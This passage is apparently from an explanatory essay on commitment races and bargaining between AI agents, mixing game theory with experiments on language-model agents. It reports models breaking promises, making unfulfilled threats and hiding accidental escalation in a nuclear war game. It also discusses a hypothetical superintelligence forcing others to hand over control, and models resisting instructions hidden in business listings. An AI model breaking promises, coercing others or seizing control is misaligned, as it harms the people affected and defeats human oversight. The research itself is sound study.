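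In these examples, the parties make the same demands as before, so an agent that would have gained by committing first still gains. The same is true of "surrogate goals", which one side can adopt alone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice threatening to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

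Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares equally about both threats. Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test several ways of making language models do this. Extra training and a three-step method both worked much better than a simple instruction. In the three-step method, which had the fewest side effects, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards, which would require less transparency in advance.

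### Would agents race harder if clashes cost less?

The benefit of making conflict less harmful depends on whether agents go on bargaining as before. Suppose a padded bumper raises the payoff from a crash in Chicken from −5 to 0. If neither driver can commit and both adjust to the bumper, each goes straight two-thirds of the time instead of a quarter, and each driver's average payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.67.

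The table below applies the same change to the earlier race, in which drivers have many chances to commit.

| Payoff from a crash | How the drivers race | Chance of committing at each opportunity | Races ending in a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | As before | 40% | 25% | 1 |
| 0 | As before | 40% | 25% | 2.25 |
| 0 | Adjusted to the cheaper crash | 80% | 67% | 1 |

If the drivers adjust, they race twice as hard and lose the whole benefit of the bumper. Representatives who still lose 3 points in a clash have no incentive to race harder. But the countries that appoint them do, and might choose more stubborn representatives because a clash won't harm the countries themselves.

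DiGiovanni recognises this moral hazard and considers two conditions that an agent might have to meet before others will join a safe Pareto improvement with it. The first, "participation independence", requires the agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. The second and stricter condition, "foreknowledge independence", requires it to make the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everybody meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of less harmful clashes. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary.

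Verifying either condition requires knowing what an agent would have done in different circumstances, which is harder than reading a single commitment. DiGiovanni and colleagues' earlier proposal for programs that renegotiate relies on precise checks of this kind. According to the agenda, one of their algorithms also needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

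Other schemes are designed to keep the incentives unchanged. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players write down symbolic moves and then act, and sometimes pay each other, according to a prior agreement. In the paper's version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9, and one driver has an extra option that it would never choose by itself but that raises the combined payoff to 8. With payments, the agreement turns every payoff into half its old value plus 2.5. If neither driver yields, each then gets −2 instead of −9, and a driver who yields gets 3 instead of 1.

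The advantage of committing first rather than second has now fallen from 4 to 2. The drivers would accept the same risk of a clash as before, because all their gains and losses have halved. But they would give up only half as much to be first, whether in money spent on speed or in time to think. This weakens the race, though it requires binding agreements on both sides and an extra option that creates more value to share.

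Ordinary Chicken has no such option, because every outcome except a crash already adds up to 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's idea of selling a contract to an outsider could help here. Suppose two drivers agree that if both write "straight", they will actually swerve, for 3 each, and each will pay the outsider 8. Each ends up with −5, as in a real crash, so neither has any reason to write "straight" more often. In the symmetric equilibrium, both write "straight" one time in sixteen. The outsider then collects 16, and so should be willing to pay 1 in advance for the contract. Half of that payment raises each driver's average from 2.5 to 3, but committing first to writing "straight" still beats committing second by 4. The drivers also need an outsider who can judge the odds and will not try to provoke a clash.

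Agents may also have to adopt these measures early. DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the agent would set its demands knowing that threats against it would do no harm, and others might refuse to cooperate. A rule that forbids an AI system from changing its goals without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human were left to ask. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that it has begun testing whether AI models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but that it has very few people to work on the problem.

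## Does it matter whether one agent improves or all of them do?

In the made-up race where an agent that commits after *n* hours of thought gets 5 − 8/*n*, becoming faster helps an agent only if its rival doesn't speed up equally. Two equally fast agents both end up with 1, whatever their speed. But if only one becomes ten times faster, it can do 20 hours' worth of thinking before its rival has done the two hours that make committing worthwhile. It then commits and gets 4.6, a gain of 3.6, while the rival still gets 1.

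The faster agent can always choose to act first. It is harder to predict who will lead when both agents can commit at the same moment and one is stronger in some other way.

### Who chooses to lead

Economists often study this with a model that Hamilton and Slutsky published in 1990. Two firms each choose a quantity in one of two periods. A firm can commit in the first period, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or wait and see what the rival did. If neither firm randomises, the model has three equilibria. In one, both firms commit immediately to the quantities they would have chosen in the ordinary simultaneous game. This equilibrium is fragile, because neither firm could lose by waiting instead and either might gain. In the other two, one firm leads and the other waits. This suggests that one firm will lead, but the model doesn't determine which one.

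*Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) breaks the tie between equilibria by giving one firm lower costs. It uses risk dominance, which picks the equilibrium that is safer to aim for when neither player knows which one the other expects.

Suppose that in the earlier market, where the price is 12 minus total output, one firm still has no costs but the other now pays 2 for each unit it makes. The efficient firm's best quantity as a leader is 7, and the other firm's is 4. Each cell lists the efficient firm's profit first.

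| | Less efficient firm waits | Less efficient firm commits to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficient firm waits** | 21.8, 7.1 | 16, 8 |
| **Efficient firm commits to 7** | 24.5, 2.25 | 7, −4 |

The efficient firm gains 2.7 by committing if its rival waits and loses 9 if its rival commits too, so committing is worthwhile if it thinks the rival is less than 23% likely to commit. The less efficient firm would gain 0.9 or lose 6.25, so it should commit only if that chance is below 12%. Both firms can work out that the efficient one can accept a higher risk that its rival commits, which gives the less efficient one even more reason to wait.

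Comparing two quantities can be misleading when firms can choose any quantity, so van Damme and Hurkens also analysed the full game. They started with two firms unsure of each other's plans and gradually adjusted each firm's expectations to match what the other would do. The less efficient firm always gave up on committing first. It had reason to be cautious because its rival was more likely to commit, would probably commit to a larger quantity, and would choose a quantity that was harder to predict.

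The result depends on how many chances the firms get to commit. With one more period, van Damme and Hurkens found that the less efficient firm leads. The efficient firm lets the first chance pass because it expects to lead at the next one, which makes it safe for its rival to commit immediately. Adding another period reverses the result again. They took this as a sign that a model with several fixed periods represents commitment poorly. The two-firm case also shows how an agent that is confident of leading later can lose the lead to a weaker one.

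Heinrich von Stackelberg, for whom this kind of leadership is named, thought in 1934 that theory could not generally settle which firm would lead. But in one numerical example he favoured the firm with lower running costs as leader, because it would lose 487.50 if both firms tried to lead, while its rival would lose 593.75. Van Damme and Hurkens pointed out that this argument depends on fixed costs. If the favoured firm's fixed costs had been 710 instead of 600, it would have lost more than its rival. Their own measure ignores fixed costs, since a firm pays them whether or not it commits.

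### Strong in what way?

The stronger competitor does not always get the better role. *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1998) found that in price competition, where each firm would rather follow, the low-cost firm leads because waiting is riskier for it than for its rival. If the cost difference is small, the high-cost firm earns the higher profit. *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership* (Karp, Schmidt and Streekstra, 2024) found that in elections where it pays to announce a policy second, the stronger candidate often goes first and moves its policy towards the status quo.

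In quantity competition, lower costs make a firm bolder because they increase its potential gain from leading by a larger proportion than its potential loss from a clash. In the example, the efficient firm stands to gain about three times as much as its rival but to lose less than one and a half times as much. Other strengths work differently. In Chicken, an ordinary driver should go straight only if the other driver is less than 25% likely to do so. If one driver has a truck, which changes that driver's payoff from a crash from −5 to −1, the threshold rises to 50%, and the truck driver becomes the natural leader.

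But suppose a driver is stronger because it can build a detour worth 4 to it, whatever the other driver does. It should now go straight only if the other is less than 10% likely to go straight, because the detour is a good alternative to risking a crash. It will usually yield, but yielding now gives it 4 instead of 1, so the value to it of committing first instead of second falls from 4 to 1.

Evidence from human players only weakly supports the idea that the stronger side leads. In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) had 30 students play 20 rounds of Hamilton and Slutsky's game, half as low-cost firms and half as high-cost firms.

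| What happened | Cases out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Both committed in the first period | 107 |
| The low-cost firm led | 94 |
| The high-cost firm led | 53 |
| Both waited | 46 |

Low-cost firms committed early more often than high-cost firms, in 201 cases against 160, but the difference was not statistically significant. The theory predicts that a low-cost leader will produce 13 units, but low-cost firms that committed early chose 13 in only 16 of the 201 cases and produced about 9 on average, the same as in simultaneous play. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the students had too little reason to wait. When both firms committed early, either could have earned only about 12.5% more by waiting and choosing the best reply.

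Clashes become less dangerous if firms first announce when they will act and only then choose quantities. Under the earlier figures for two equal firms, a firm that goes early earns 16 instead of 9 if its rival also goes early, and 18 instead of 16 if its rival goes late, so both should go early. But when Fonseca, Müller and Normann tested this version in *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (2005), a substantial share of people chose the later period. People seem more reluctant to take the lead than these models imply, even when it is safe.

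### One more step of reasoning

Agents may also differ in how far ahead they reason. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, applied a model of such differences to Hamilton and Slutsky's game with two equal-cost firms. The simplest players choose at random. One-step thinkers believe everyone else chooses at random. They wait, because they can't influence a random player but can adapt to what it has done. Two-step thinkers believe they face a mixture of both types. If they expect enough one-step thinkers, they commit to a large quantity, because a one-step thinker will see it and produce less.

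The profits in this game show what happens when one player, or both, learns to reason one step further.

| Who meets | Profits |
|---|---|
| Two one-step thinkers | 64 and 64 |
| A two-step thinker and a one-step thinker | 70 and 49 |
| Two two-step thinkers | 40 and 40 |

If only one agent improves, it gains 6 and the other loses 15. If both improve, each loses 24 because both commit to 10 units and flood the market.

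The model assumes that each player thinks they reason further than everyone else. Two-step thinkers who recognised each other would know that a large commitment was dangerous. The loss therefore comes from each player improving without realising that the other has improved too, which could easily happen to agents that are changing quickly.

With some random error added, the model fitted students' choices in an earlier experiment better than a mixture of equilibrium play and random choice did. The estimated average was 1.3 steps of reasoning in the first five rounds and 1.7 over all 30. These estimates describe the group, and nobody measured each student's depth of reasoning.

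### Does raw power outweigh bargaining position?

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay about commitment races doubted that they matter much between unequal agents. A threatened agent will concede no more than it would lose if the threat were carried out. If an agent can get 100 when left alone, and a threatener can take away at most 3, then even a perfect negotiator cannot push the agent below 97. An agent strong enough to do great harm probably has little need for the other's cooperation. The commenter concluded that raw power, including intelligence, will always matter more than an advantage in negotiation. Blackmail would be important only if the agents were similarly strong or if destroying were much easier than creating, and the commenter thought both unlikely.

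Kokotajlo agreed that raw power is very useful and may generally be more desirable than bargaining power. He accepted that this kind of bargaining might not matter much if one AI system became far stronger than everyone else on Earth and credible commitments were hard to make. But he thought the race would remain wherever agents can make commitments.

The limit on threats is sound, as the driver with a detour illustrates, but it concerns the power to do harm, which need not match an agent's other abilities. Parfit's islander with a bomb could enslave a companion without being cleverer or more productive than the companion. If weak agents can do a lot of damage, a strong agent may have more to lose from a clash than they do, and so more reason to yield.

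Another commenter thought the race depended on knowledge rather than time. An agent that can foresee the consequences of its commitments gives up less by making them, whereas a less informed agent needs to stay flexible. The commenter therefore expected more powerful agents to beat weaker ones most of the time. Kokotajlo replied that knowledge is not the same as power. An ignorant agent might commit to war unless it gets its way, and a better-informed one might foresee this and give in, much as the unbounded player gave in to a simple machine. Foresight still reduces what an agent gives up by committing, which helps it choose a good commitment, but it doesn't make the other side yield.

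### Would the strongest exploit the rest?

Wei Dai worried about a world in which some agents handle threats well and most don't. He thought humans were rather bad at it. He noted that people give in to empty threats, governments often negotiate with terrorists, and film heroes often do what the villain demands. AI systems that learned from humans or deferred to them might be no better. Dai imagined a top tier of superintelligences, built by unusually wise or lucky civilisations, that would cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else they could.

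Kokotajlo compared this to how the most capable people form an elite in human societies, which he thought was typically not that bad. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnappers don't seize a tenth of the population every year. Governments suppress kidnapping and practise a much milder version themselves by jailing people who don't pay their taxes. He expected AI systems to argue, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually set up a stable society with rules.

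Dai answered that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work, avoid making them so unhappy that they rebel, and spend resources watching them. A superintelligence could escape all of these limits by demanding that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control. Kokotajlo acknowledged many such differences, wanted to study them, and said he was not very confident in his view.

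The kidnapping example also depends on governments being stronger than kidnappers. If the agents best at making threats are also the strongest, no stronger agent can stop them. Weaker agents could still unite, as Kokotajlo suggested in the same discussion, but they would have to do so before the strongest could deal with them one at a time.

### Playing Go against a copy of yourself

When all agents improve together, none gains a lead, and Martín Soto argued that they won't necessarily use their new abilities to avoid wasteful fights. It is usually sensible to assume that a superintelligence could solve problems that look impossible to us, but that assumption works only for problems whose difficulty stays fixed. As a Go program improves, it can beat a human more easily but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too.

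Soto thought that avoiding waste in bargaining is more like playing the copy. As agents become more intelligent, they find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share. Their ability to coordinate might improve much faster than their ability to trick each other, so that agents above some level of intelligence cooperate easily, but he regarded this as an extra assumption that somebody would have to defend.

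The comparison with Go has an important weakness. In Go, whatever one player gains the other loses, so a copy has no reason to help. In Chicken, the two payoffs add up to 6 without a crash and −10 with one. If the drivers crash with probability *c*, the average payoff per driver is 3 − 8*c*. Shared improvement cannot give both drivers a larger share of the total, but both want *c* to be as low as possible, and a smarter opponent can help with that.

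Whether shared improvement is good for the drivers therefore depends on how it changes the crash probability, *c*. More frequent chances to commit raised *c* from 6% to as much as 25% and cut the average payoff from 2.5 to about 1. Reliably tossing a coin for the road would reduce *c* to zero and give each driver an average of 3. If more capable drivers can do both, and the coin toss works in a fraction *s* of encounters while they race to commit in the rest, their average payoff is 1 + 2*s*. They do better than drivers who can do neither only if the coin toss works more than three-quarters of the time.

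Soto also mentioned an exception that matters more for bargaining than he suggested. If Go had a winning strategy that a real program could carry out, a program that found it would have nothing left to learn. Similarly, in program games, an opponent facing a program that swerves only for its own copy can't get more than 1 by submitting anything else, however clever the opponent is. So once two agents have both settled on this program, neither can gain by outsmarting the other. But extra intelligence doesn't guarantee that both will settle on the same program.

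### Will capable agents decide alike?

That problem would disappear if all sufficiently capable agents came to make decisions in the same way and knew it. Yudkowsky is optimistic because he expects something like this. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly sane and extremely intelligent beings, who knew this about each other, would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommended being equally suspicious of any argument that such beings must race to commit.

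In Chicken, two drivers who know that they will choose alike should both swerve, since any other shared policy risks a crash and averages less than 3. They don't even have to be sure. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will make the same choice as it does, and that the other will swerve otherwise. It expects 3 from swerving and only 2 from going straight. (This again requires the driver to reason as if its own choice settles its counterpart's.)

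Kokotajlo gave another reason to expect some convergence. Agents that understand commitment races can see that being a narrow consequentialist invites bullying, so they have an incentive to become something else. He also thought agents would rarely start out as narrow consequentialists unless somebody deliberately built them that way, because their history would probably have given them some defences against exploitation.

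But agents can correct the same mistake in different ways. DiGiovanni suspected that his disagreement with Yudkowsky might depend on whether all superintelligent agents would adopt the same decision procedure and expect each other to. He thought there was a real chance that they would not. Well-informed people still disagree about what counts as doing well in the standard puzzles of decision theory, which he took as evidence that intelligence alone may not settle the matter.

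Soto added that agents cannot simply agree to use the correct decision theory, because they would need a decision theory to judge which one is correct. An AI system's decision procedure may depend on its training and history, and the system may make lasting commitments before further thought brings its beliefs closer to those of others. Soto put the chance that most superintelligences would converge and coordinate easily at less than 50%.

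There may also be no simple procedure for capable agents to converge on. Kokotajlo raised the possibility that in realistic situations, with many different agents learning about each other over a long time, most humans would do better than any simple decision theory. If so, capable agents would rely on complicated judgement shaped by experience, as people do, and two agents with excellent judgement could still disagree about who should yield.

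Even a shared procedure would not be enough if the agents started with mistaken beliefs about each other, as the two updateless drivers who crashed did.

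## What do experiments with AI agents show?

Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can now shop, bargain and play war games for people. Researchers can watch what these agents do when somebody else moves first, but the same behaviour can have different causes. A driver who swerves for a committed opponent may have worked out that 1 is better than −5, or may just go along with whoever acts first. A driver who refuses to swerve may hope to deter later opponents, or may have learned to stand firm because training rewarded it.

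### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' AI agents deal with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searches the listings, asks questions, receives proposals and pays for one. Every model tested strongly preferred the first proposal to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it under some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

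The leading models chose mainly by the order in which proposals arrived and showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results. Businesses therefore gain a large advantage from speed, but it differs from the advantage of committing first in Chicken, where the second driver's best option is to swerve. A customer's agent could instead wait and compare proposals.

Taking the first proposal hurts the customer only if a later one would have been better. The experiment values a suitable meal at twice the average price. If that average is $10, a customer who pays it gains $10 from a suitable meal but loses $10 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating they asked for. When agents got 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was partly because more of the early proposals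 came from unsuitable businesses.

Stronger models resisted manipulation better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake credentials, scare stories and instructions hidden in business descriptions, while GPT-4o and two small open models often paid businesses that used these tactics. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also among the models most inclined to take the first proposal, so resistance to manipulation evidently does not make an agent willing to wait for other proposals.

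### Rejecting a bad offer

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested a setup closer to an ultimatum. Three copies of one model acted as representatives of different groups, with instructions to earn as much as possible for the group they spoke for. One of them asked for a plan, a second picked the single plan that would be put to the vote, and then all three voted. If any of them voted no, each group received a fallback payoff.

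With Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped every group. The other 83 offers would have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative voted no every time.

The model rejected an offer worse than the fallback, as a best-responder would, so it was not simply accepting whatever came first. But the votes do not show whether it would accept a stingy offer that still beat the fallback. A best-responder would always accept that offer, while an agent following Yudkowsky's rule would sometimes reject it.

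The proposers used their first move badly. Two of the four available plans would have helped everybody, so a random choice would have picked one of them about half the time. The model proposed one in only 6 of 60 games, although it had been given the payoffs and the requirement of three yes votes. When Ali also showed it how many groups gained under each plan, the number rose to 31. A first mover has to predict how others will respond, and a model that does this poorly can fail to benefit from moving first.

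The voting rule mattered too. In an earlier study with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, all at one group's expense. When every representative had a veto, only two passed, and both helped everyone.

### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The three models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and announced an intention. Each side then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

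The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. If drivers in Chicken swerved that rarely for a committed opponent, committing would be worth −2.3 on average, compared with 1 for yielding. But these threats were only announcements, and to judge their effect we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

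Backing threats with action made little immediate difference to whether opponents de-escalated. GPT-5.2 made 241 threats and often failed to follow them up, while Claude made 34 and acted more consistently. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. Agents that chose their best response to credible threats should have given way to Claude more often, although the two models made their threats in different circumstances. Actual nuclear strikes worked no better. Opponents de-escalated after 18% of them by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

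No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although the ladder of actions included eight ways to do so. Payne suggests that training may make models better at escalating than at giving in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The instructions could also explain it, because some gave the models good reason to stand firm. In one scenario, both leaders read that their allies would reconsider their alliances if they backed down. In another, the declining power read that backing down would set off challenges around the world.

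Payne also reports a modest first-mover advantage, based on the side in the role of aggressor winning 10 of the 18 games between different models. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 18 tosses about 41% of the time. The aggressor also didn't move first, because both sides chose simultaneously on every turn.

Better prediction did not obviously hurt any of the models. Claude made the most accurate forecasts and won the most games against other models, 8 out of 12. Unlike the predictor in Chicken, which yields, Claude used its forecasts to decide when to press harder. It won only 2 out of 6 games with a deadline, partly because it failed to foresee sudden escalation by GPT-5.2.

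GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In the games without a deadline, its opponents learned that it would hold back, and they escalated. Under a deadline, it became far more aggressive, and opponents who still expected restraint were unprepared. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

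In 18 of the 21 games, the software replaced at least one nuclear-level action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the move. No model told its opponent that such a move was an accident, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. In Chicken, a driver who refuses to yield to threats could make the same mistake and crash into a car whose steering has jammed.

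### What training contributes

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people rate highly. Raters may prefer peaceful answers even in a game where escalation would win. If so, the deadline results suggest that this training sets a high threshold for escalation but doesn't rule it out. Payne adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

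Other experiments show more directly that training can determine how a model responds to an opponent. Oesterheld and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat, using the model's answers to ordinary threats as examples. The model could therefore learn how often to give in without working out whether giving in was wise. The researchers note that similar methods could make an agent give in less often to ordinary threats. A model's refusal to give in during an experiment may therefore reflect only a policy that its developer chose.

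Training can also affect how a model reasons about other agents. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on games in which a model plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Defecting earns more whatever the copy does, so the training strengthened reasoning that led to defection and weakened the idea that both copies would choose alike. Afterwards, the model's answers to abstract questions also favored causal decision theory more than before. That theory judges an act only by what it causes, so an agent following it would be like the driver in Chicken who regards the prediction as fixed and has no clear reason to go straight.

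Some evidence suggests that more capable models are more likely to play best responses. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot games such as the prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they reasoned at length first. They also cite studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. If this tendency carries over to Chicken, stronger models will swerve more often for a driver who has committed to going straight, which makes committing first more valuable. But a model can choose to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without considering its opponent, so its defection is weak evidence of how it adapts to an opponent's move.

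### Reading and predicting other agents

To compare how well different models read programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed each model the code of the same 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. These are the results without a prompt to reason step by step, though o4-mini does so by default.

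| Model | Accuracy on the original code | Accuracy with all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.6% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Larger versions of GPT-4.1 read the code more accurately. Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the difference, raising accuracy on the original code to 82.2% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 85.1% for the full model.

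In Chicken, the same improvement could hurt a model that always best-responds to its own predictions. With Nano's 60.2% accuracy, an opponent who knew about the predictor would swerve, and the predictor's average payoff would be 4.2. With Mini's 72.6%, the opponent would go straight, and the predictor's average payoff would be −0.6. The two models fall on either side of the two-thirds threshold, though accuracy on prisoner's dilemma programs may not carry over to other games.

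Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The agents wrote new programs ten times and could read the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. Some had instructions to deceive when it helped. They tried feints and other tricks but didn't score much better than their opponents. All the agents used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger one would have gained an advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, stubbornly defecting also brings no advantage, because the best reply to a program that always defects is to defect as well.

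In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studied agents that influence each other without communicating. One reader thought the work showed that some models reason "superrationally", expecting agents who think as they do to make the same choice. The reader added that this is not enough for different models to cooperate, because a model that wrongly expects others to reason as it does can be exploited. The reader pointed to some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

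An opponent may be able to predict a model without reading its code. A project listed by MATS, a research and training programme, used 5 to 10 sample scenarios to forecast how models would behave in other strategic situations. On average, the forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour. If an opponent could tell from a few encounters that a model usually yields, it would have good reason to commit first.

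### A test of commitment itself

None of these experiments lets agents decide when to make a binding commitment that the other side can see and respond to, and no published test seems to. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents do control timing, deciding in each period whether to attack without knowing how many periods there are. But the first attack ends the game, so the other side cannot respond.

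*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* builds on games in which agents first make commitments and then act. A commitment can rule out some of an agent's actions, and the other agents can respond to it when they act. But all the agents commit in the same phase, so none can gain by committing before the others.

Announcements alone are a poor substitute for commitments. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that leading models easily break public promises when doing so benefits them. To give every model the same temptations, the researchers chose the promises for them, so the test can't show when a model would choose to make one.

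Recent experiments use a wider range of situations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers nuclear proliferation and arms control as well as escalation, and *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes both Chicken and quantity competition, though the firms in its quantity game choose at the same time. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) labels a message between AI drivers as a threat only if the sender says it will make the other's position worse unless the other changes its behavior, so a message that only mentions that talks might fail does not count.

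A more direct test could use Chicken with the usual payoffs. Each agent would have a button that permanently removed its option to swerve. The software would enforce this and notify the other agent. In half of the games, the experimenters would choose at random who committed and when, which would separate the advantage of committing first from other traits of agents that tend to commit early. In the other half, the agents would choose for themselves. One opponent in ten could have jammed steering, which the agent would discover halfway through the game, so that waiting had some value.

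The experimenters could vary capability by using different sizes of one model, or by giving the same model more or less time to reason. They would make one side more capable first, and then both. About 80 games per version would usually be enough to distinguish a model that swerves 80% of the time from one that swerves 60%. Testing three versions of the encounter would help identify why a model yields or refuses.

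| What the agent faces | If it defers to whoever moves first | If it best-responds | If training taught it to refuse demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent that has committed to going straight | Swerves | Swerves | Goes straight |
| The same opponent, but a crash is worth 2 to the agent | Swerves | Goes straight | Goes straight |
| An opponent whose steering has jammed by accident | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |

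An agent that goes straight in all three cases is stubborn in general, whether or not anybody is making a demand.

A refusal that comes from training can look like a reasoned attempt at deterrence. Experimenters could distinguish the two by telling the agent what share of later opponents would learn of its policy and settle for a fair outcome instead of committing. If the agent refuses equally often when the share is 10% and when it is 90%, well below and well above the earlier threshold of 37.5%, it is not taking deterrence into account.
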